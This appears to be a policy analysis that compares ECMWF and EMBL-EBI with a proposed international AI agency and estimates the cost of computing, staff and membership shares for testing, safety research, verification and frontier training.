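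DeepMind controls the model and decides which predictions to provide, while EMBL-EBI runs the website and connects it to other databases. DeepMind cannot withdraw the licence for structures it has already released, but it can keep later work private.

In May 2024 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures and also how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. At first it offered outsiders only a website with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. Many scientists objected. That November DeepMind released the code, but it gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied for them. Nothing suggests that hosting earlier AlphaFold predictions gave EMBL-EBI any say in these terms.

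ECMWF's approach cost more than EMBL-EBI's, but ECMWF can change, inspect and keep running its model without a company's permission. EMBL-EBI's approach gave biologists an enormous resource quickly and cheaply. An AI agency that published companies' data or test results could follow EMBL-EBI, but it should get a permanent licence and a promise of updates before its users come to depend on that material.

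### Did data matter more than computing?

Both histories seem to show that good public data mattered more than large computers. The training runs were certainly small. A processor's maximum speed multiplied by the running time gives an upper limit on the computing used. An A100 can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision common in AI training, so for AIFS the limit is

64 × 604,800 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ = 1.2 × 10²² operations

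DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's AI processors for about 11 days, which gives an upper limit of about 0.75 × 10²² operations. This limit and the one for AIFS, ECMWF's AI forecasting model, are both around 1% of the 10²⁴ operations above which MAGIC, the proposed global AI consortium, would have had a monopoly on training. Estimates for the largest language models of 2025 are above 10²⁶ operations, more than 8,000 times the limit for AIFS.

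The models are small too. AIFS ENS has 229 million parameters and AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million, while the largest open-weight language models have a trillion or more. ECMWF could afford to train AIFS after companies had shown that it was possible, but a public body with a similar budget could not afford to train a frontier language model.

The data was also expensive to make. A supercomputer produced ERA5 by processing decades of observations, so some of the computing that AIFS saved had already been used to make its training data. Experimental protein structures cost even more. At an often-quoted average of $100,000 each, the 170,000 that AlphaFold learned from would have cost $17 billion. Much of the effort went into producing the data, over decades and at public expense, before the companies started.

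Open data also helps everyone equally. It let the companies get ahead, and later it let ECMWF catch up. Once several teams have the same data, differences in computing and design may matter more. The central part of WeatherNext 3 has 32 layers instead of its predecessor's 24, and each layer is a third wider. The number of parameters in such a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so this part is about 2.4 times as large. But WeatherNext 3 also used new satellite and weather-station data, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from size.

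The evidence that trust mattered is weaker. Weather services were willing to use AIFS partly because they knew ECMWF, and DeepMind chose a partner that biologists already relied on. But nobody knows how AIFS would have done if an unknown organisation had released it, and Google's models reached a huge audience through its own products without the help of a treaty body's reputation.

A public body can probably keep up with companies when the training data is public, the methods are published and a competitive model is cheap to train. All three conditions held for weather forecasting in 2023, but none reliably holds for frontier language models now. Companies train these models on private and purchased material as well as public text, and they learn from what their users do.

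### What an AI agency could collect instead

An AI agency would start with no equivalent of ERA5 or the Protein Data Bank. If its job was to test models rather than build them, it could still collect data that no single company has, beginning with incident records.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An international agency could combine such reports from many countries and look for failures that appear in several companies' models. A company sees only its own failures and has little reason to tell its rivals about them.

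Incident reports would be a much poorer record than weather observations. A weather station reports every hour, whether or not there is a storm, so forecasters know how rare storms are. Companies would report only the failures they noticed, so a careful company might look worse than a careless one. The agency should also collect random samples of ordinary use, with personal details removed, to estimate how often each kind of failure happens. Companies would resist this more than reporting incidents, because the samples would reveal what their customers do.

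Private test sets would be easier to build, but they lose value as they age, unlike ERA5, which becomes more useful with each year of weather. A test stops being useful once its questions leak or every model can pass it, so an agency would have to keep writing new ones. Repeating some old tests on each new model would also let it build up a record of how dangerous abilities develop, which would become more useful over time.

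For this, the agency would need to keep old models as well as old tests. If it invented a better test for deception in 2030, it would want to run that test on models from 2027 to see when the problem began, but companies often withdraw models after a year or two. Storing the models would be manageable, since a model with a trillion parameters takes about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and 500 of them would fit in one petabyte. Companies would worry much more about theft. As a compromise, each company could keep its own retired models for ten years and run the agency's tests on them when asked.

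The agency would need a legal right to see models before it could collect most of this. Weather services and biologists gain from sharing their data, and journals will not publish a new protein structure unless its authors deposit it. AI companies have no such incentive to show an agency their most worrying results. Governments could create one by barring companies from selling a frontier model until the agency had tested it. The agency would then have something companies needed, as ECMWF does with its analysis, even if the agency's computers were far smaller than the companies'.

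A right of access would also give the agency a reason to stay technically strong. Its staff would often have only a few weeks to understand models that the developers had studied for months. They could practise by training small models, and ECMWF's experience suggests that this need not be expensive. ECMWF's scientists learned enough from building AIFS to find weaknesses in it and to develop a training method that larger companies adopted.

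## What computing would cost an international AI agency, and where the comparison breaks down

ECMWF trained its AI weather model cheaply, but an AI agency would have to run language models thousands of times larger. The cost would depend mainly on the task. Testing, safety research and verification would together cost roughly €260 million a year, less than EMBL's income. Training frontier models would cost at least ten times as much.

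### The price of a processor

EuroHPC's purchase of an AI supercomputer in Bologna provides a good recent public price. The machine is for IT4LIA, a centre on the same campus as ECMWF's data centre that gives companies and researchers computing time. The award notice, EuroHPC JU's *IT4LIA AI-Optimised Supercomputer* (2026), records five bids and a 72-month contract worth €290 million. The price covers the machine, delivery, installation and maintenance, and the EU is paying half (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

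EuroHPC expects the machine to exceed 160 exaflops at the low precision used for running AI models. Nvidia rates GPUs of this type at about 20 petaflops each, so there are probably about 8,000 of them. That makes about €36,000 per GPU, including its share of the network and storage. Over five years, the yearly cost of owning one looks like this:

| Cost of one GPU | Per year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
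| Machine and maintenance | €7,250 | Bologna's price, spread over five years |
| Electricity | €3,500 | 2 kilowatts with cooling, at €0.20 per kilowatt-hour |
| Building | €1,000 | €10 million per megawatt, spread over 20 years |
| Total | About €12,000 | No free building from a host state |

At $1.15 to the euro, the total is about $1.58 an hour if the GPU runs constantly. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median asking price of $5.45 an hour for the newest generation in November 2026, so owning a GPU would be cheaper than renting one if it were busy more than about 30% of the time.

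Staff are the other large cost. The budget below allows €200,000 a year for each person, including pensions, allowances and office space. *The Italian HPC and AI infrastructure for Science and Innovation* (Bassini, 2025) reports that Cineca, which will run the Bologna machine, has about 1,000 employees and spends about €130 million a year on everything, or about €130,000 per employee. The budgeted figure is generous for a computing centre, but an agency would be competing with AI companies for some of its staff.

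### Testing, research and verification

Some of the estimates depend on how long a machine would take to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, uses a formula that gives the number of GPU-hours:

GPU-hours = operations / (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

Epoch AI assumes that developers achieve 15% to 35% of peak speed in the main part of training. At 30% of a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, a Bologna GPU would do 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.

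Memory is the limiting factor for testing. A model with two trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so one copy needs about 16 GPUs, including working space. An agency running 40 copies each of three such models would need 1,920 GPUs, or about 2,000 with a few spares. The GPUs would cost €24 million a year. A staff of 150, including 100 evaluators, would cost another €30 million.

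Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser in a recent security test, for about $1,000 each. The agency could pay for about 27,000 attempts at that price each year with the money its testing GPUs would cost.

Old tests also get cheaper quickly. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that, across five benchmarks, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Most of the testing budget would therefore go on the newest models and the longest tasks.

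Safety research could use almost any amount of computing, so the estimate is for one machine the size of Bologna's. IT4LIA has given 461 AI projects 38 million GPU-hours on existing machines, or about 82,000 each, according to a presentation by the IT4LIA AI Factory. A hundred safety projects of that size would use about 940 GPUs all year, leaving 7,000 of the machine's GPUs for larger experiments.

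The whole machine could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about 39 days. That assumes the training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the figure in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The machine would reach MAGIC's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than two days. With 200 staff, this research programme would cost €136 million a year.

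Verification would depend more on inspectors than on computing power. The estimate allows for 250 staff, €10 million for travel and equipment, and 500 GPUs to re-run samples of the training that companies report. With those GPUs, the agency could repeat a thousandth of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is in the range of the largest models of 2025, in about 15 days. The company would have to hand over the relevant data, code and intermediate weights.

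| Task | GPUs | Power | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 2,000 | 4 MW | 150 | €54 million |
| Safety research | 8,000 | 16 MW | 200 | €136 million |
| Verification | 500 | 1 MW | 250 | €66 million |
| All three | 10,500 | 21 MW | 600 | €256 million |

The agency would have about as many staff as ECMWF but need twice the power supply of ECMWF's data centre. Computing would take up half of its budget, compared with 14% at ECMWF, so the agency would be much more exposed to chip prices.

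The least certain figure is the number of GPUs in the new Bologna machine. EuroHPC JU expects all of IT4LIA's machines together to have more than 20,000. NVIDIA counts over 15,000 in Leonardo and 1,328 in its extension, LISA, so the new machine could have as few as 4,000. In that case each GPU would cost twice as much, and the three tasks would cost about €332 million a year.

Renting 10,500 GPUs at Sarı's median price would cost €436 million a year instead of €126 million. A long contract would lower that, but supply is unreliable. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how hard it is to rent a large cluster in 2026.

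### Training frontier models

The research machine would need more than two and a half years to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A frontier laboratory needs a much larger machine. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading training run of 2026 would cost $1.1 billion and the leading cluster $5.7 billion. The cluster costs more because a single run uses only part of the cluster's working life.

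At Bologna's price, $5.7 billion would buy roughly 140,000 GPUs, which could finish the same run in under two months. Frontier hardware becomes outdated quickly, so their cost is spread over three years, at €1.7 billion a year. Electricity and buildings would add about €630 million a year. A staff of 1,000, at €400,000 each to compete with company pay, would bring the annual total to about €2.7 billion. The site would draw 280 megawatts, 28 times the supply of ECMWF's data centre.

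This is probably too low. Abecassis and colleagues extended past trends, a method they warn is unreliable. They also note that Anthropic's chief executive expected single runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. A laboratory also needs computing for experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that companies run many trials before training the model they release. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025. The agency's cluster would cost about two thirds as much to run.

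*Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a more ambitious European version. It suggests buying some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips and dividing them among at most five campuses. Each superchip has two GPUs, so the full order would cost €14.5 billion at Bologna's price per GPU. Buildings would add about €8 billion and three years of electricity about €4 billion. The total is nearly €27 billion before staff and data, so the think tank's estimate of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years looks realistic.

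Neither version would keep its place for long. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading cluster to cost $20.6 billion by 2028, nearly four times their figure for 2026. At that rate of growth, an agency that replaced its cluster after three years would have to spend about seven times as much as it first did to regain the same place.

### The budget beside real sums

Anthropic's spending shows how fast the cost of frontier AI computing has risen. It spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It then spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). These sums include the cost of serving customers, which an agency could largely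 avoid.

The EU is planning its own large sites, called AI gigafactories. In July 2026 it opened bidding for up to seven, at a total cost of €30 billion. It hopes to raise over €10 billion in public money and €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened.

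The table lists the estimates in order alongside sums that governments and companies pay or plan to pay. Currency conversions use rates of CHF 0.93 and £0.87 to the euro.

| Item | Per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's Atos contract | €20 million | Paid |
| AI agency: testing | €54 million | Estimate |
| Bologna AI machine over five years, before power and staff | €58 million | Contracted |
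| AI agency: verification | €66 million | Estimate |
| States' contributions to ECMWF, 2024 | €72 million | Paid |
| AI agency: safety research | €136 million | Estimate |
| Members' contributions to EMBL, 2025 | €162 million | Paid |
| Members' contributions to CERN, 2026 | €1.3 billion | Agreed |
| AI agency: training on one leading cluster | €2.7 billion | Estimate |
| EU gigafactories, if spread over five years | €6 billion | Planned, mostly private |
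| CERN for AI | €10–12 billion | Proposed |
| Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter 2026 rate | €35 billion | Paid |

Testing or verification alone would cost less than states already pay ECMWF. All three smaller tasks together would cost 1.6 times what EMBL's members contribute, but about a fifth of what CERN's members contribute. Training on one leading cluster would cost twice what CERN's members contribute, and CERN for AI would cost eight or nine times what they contribute. Governments already fund one treaty body on this scale, the European Space Agency, whose yearly budget of over €7 billion comes mostly from its member states. That budget would be more than enough for one leading cluster but not for CERN for AI.

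### Dividing the bill

CERN's scale for 2026 divides costs by national income among 25 states, so it gives a quick estimate of each state's bill for testing, research and verification. To add the United States and China, the table uses rounded national incomes of $26 trillion for CERN's members combined, $31 trillion for the United States and $19 trillion for China.

| Share of €256 million | CERN's members only | With the United States | With the United States and China |
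|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €52 million | €24 million | €18 million |
| United Kingdom | €39 million | €18 million | €13 million |
| France | €33 million | €15 million | €11 million |
| Estonia | €430,000 | €200,000 | €150,000 |
| United States | – | €139 million | €104 million |
| China | – | – | €64 million |

Germany's bill in the first column is about a fifth of what it pays CERN. American membership would save Germany €28 million a year, and Chinese membership another €6 million. If the agency trained frontier models on one cluster, Germany would owe about €550 million if neither country joined and €250 million if the United States did, so the temptation to accept American conditions would be much greater.

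The main reason to include the United States and China is that most of the machines are there. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. An agency with neither country as a member could inspect at most about 18% of it. If both joined, the United States would pay 41% of the budget and could block the budget alone under ECMWF's two-thirds rule. China would pay 25% and would need another member's support to block it.

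Neither the United States nor China seems close to joining. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission suggested a new international body to set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. If Britain and France also stayed out of an agency based on CERN's membership, Germany's bill for the three smaller tasks would rise from €52 million to €73 million. Germany could still afford that, but the agency would have no authority over most of the leading companies.

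### Where ECMWF and EMBL are poor guides

ECMWF's members all want better forecasts, and a better forecast for France does not make Germany's worse. This helps explain why they keep paying and why they can share a supercomputer by formula. By contrast, governments may see a frontier model as an advantage over one another, and many are already buying computers separately. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* found that 59% of the government-backed AI projects it counted were for infrastructure. It counted more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

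Rivalry between governments is a serious objection to training a shared frontier model, but a weaker one to testing models. Even rival governments want to know whether a model can help terrorists make a weapon. But each would like full reports on the others' models and some discretion over reports on its own. The treaty should therefore require the agency to send the same report to every member at the same time, so that no government can ask for a delay.

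ECMWF and EMBL also threaten few companies. Weather firms use ECMWF's data and drug companies use EMBL-EBI's, so both organisations get cooperation without having to compel it. An AI company, however, could lose a lot of money if its model failed a safety test. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If a failed test delayed a new model by two weeks and cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue over that period, it would lose $126 million, about twice the agency's yearly testing budget. The agency therefore could not rely on goodwill for its data the way ECMWF and EMBL do.

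The best reply is that companies in other industries already accept this kind of examination. Drug companies submit their products to regulators because they cannot sell them otherwise. AI companies might prefer one demanding international test to twenty national ones, if the governments agreed to accept its results.

The right to publish matters because outsiders would have to take an AI agency's judgement on trust if it kept its evidence secret. ECMWF earned its reputation because anyone can check its forecasts against the weather. An AI agency could have two teams in different countries test each model without seeing each other's results, and publish how often they disagreed. It could also release the full tests once a model was obsolete. By then, if costs keep falling as Roodman found, universities could cheaply repeat many of the tests on models of similar ability.

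European membership probably made cost-sharing and hosting easier, because ECMWF's and EMBL's members had similar laws and were used to working together. CERN offers some evidence that a wider group can share costs. India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, are both associate members. India is contributing CHF 18.9 million in 2026, more than the Czech Republic pays as a full member, and Pakistan is contributing CHF 2.0 million. However, CERN's associates together pay only 3.5% as much as its full members. India and Pakistan's membership shows that rivals will help pay for the same laboratory, but not that they could control one together.

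Time is the hardest difference to address. ECMWF and EMBL had fifty years to build staff, software and trust. The UN Secretary-General wants a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing installed each quarter doubles every nine months. If that continued, the quarterly amount would grow about a hundredfold during a single five-year supercomputer contract. Replacing a supercomputer every four or five years, as ECMWF does, would be far too slow for frontier training, though it might be tolerable for testing.

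Public bodies can sometimes buy faster than ECMWF does. In October 2025, EuroHPC opened the Bologna tender and ECMWF opened the one for its next supercomputer. EuroHPC signed its contract on 14 April 2026, eight months before ECMWF's contract is due to start. ECMWF has a harder job, because its new machine must take over a daily service without interruption. EuroHPC was itself behind schedule, since it had expected to have the machine from the beginning of 2026.

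A new agency could save more time by starting inside an existing organisation. Petropoulos and colleagues favour making CERN for AI a joint undertaking under EU law, the same legal form as EuroHPC. This would avoid waiting for national parliaments to ratify a treaty, but it would put the agency inside the EU system. Their plan also includes money from private partners, which could work for a laboratory but would be a poor arrangement for a body that judged those partners' models.

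### Should states build a joint laboratory?

The LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects mainly to the order of priorities. It argues that if catastrophe could be months or a few years away, governments should first agree on limits and then create an inspection agency. Talk of building something together is more attractive than talk of bans, so it may take up the time of politicians who could be negotiating bans.

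The budget supports part of this argument. Verification would cost €66 million a year, about a fortieth of the cost of training on one leading cluster. A large laboratory would not by itself stop anyone else from training a dangerous model. But governments could fund both verification and safety research within an ordinary science budget. Chatham House notes that no single global institution coordinates research into safer AI. An agency could begin to fill that gap with the smaller research machine.

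Abecassis and colleagues make the strongest case for the laboratory. They argue that countries other than the United States and China must either depend on foreign models or fall behind. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries save money by sharing that cost, although the cost of running the model grows with the number of users. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in these other countries. They also think the project would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because its members would still gain skilled people, good data and more influence in negotiations.

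Their worry about dependence has looked better founded since June 2026. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that users had suddenly lost access to two Anthropic models because of an American export-control decision in which Europe had no say. Users would have kept access to a jointly owned model.

The laboratory would still need American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. This is a smaller weakness than relying on a foreign model, because GPUs the laboratory already has would keep running when a new export rule takes effect. It would be vulnerable whenever it had to replace or expand its cluster, which at the frontier is every year or two.

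The supporters' timetable has not held up well. In November 2025, they expected France's Alice Recoque supercomputer in 2026 and five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) now gives 2027 for Alice Recoque, and the EU opened the gigafactory bidding only in July. In the supporters' comparison of known AI clusters, the six G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100s in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The 140,000-GPU cluster would have more than four times the computing power of those six countries' known clusters combined.

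They reply that clever design can make up for some of the gap, as DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier at lower cost. That is a fair point about getting close, but those companies could take risks and change direction without asking a council of governments. An intergovernmental laboratory would need the same freedom, and its members would have to accept that some expensive experiments would fail.

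### Legal access or computers of its own

Some people would rather give an agency legal powers than computers. The 21-country statement is closer to this view. It calls for mandatory testing before release and for outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, but none of the demands Stanciuc lists involves public computers. Under this approach, the agency would test each model on its developer's machines, which can already run it at full scale. The agency would avoid the risk of storing model weights and would not have to replace outdated hardware.

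The opposing view is that an agency without computers cannot check what it is told. Developers could watch or influence any tests they hosted. If the agency could not re-run a sample of a training run itself, it would have to ask the company to do so or accept the company's records. Decisions like the American one in June could also interrupt its tests. Evaluators halfway through testing one of those two models through Anthropic's interface might have had to stop.

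Processors help only if the agency also has a model's weights, and only a law can make an unwilling company hand them over, so legal access has to come first. Without it, the agency would be limited to open-weight models and whatever companies chose to share. It could still do useful work, since GLM 5.3, the model that broke into Firefox, is open-weight and anyone can test it without permission.

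Cost is a weak reason for an international AI agency not to have its own computers. The 2,500 GPUs for testing and verification would cost about €30 million a year, which is 50% more than the annual cost of ECMWF's Atos contract and less than a thousandth of what Anthropic now spends on computing. The agency could start with a few hundred GPUs for open-weight models and buy the rest once its members had passed laws giving it access to closed models.
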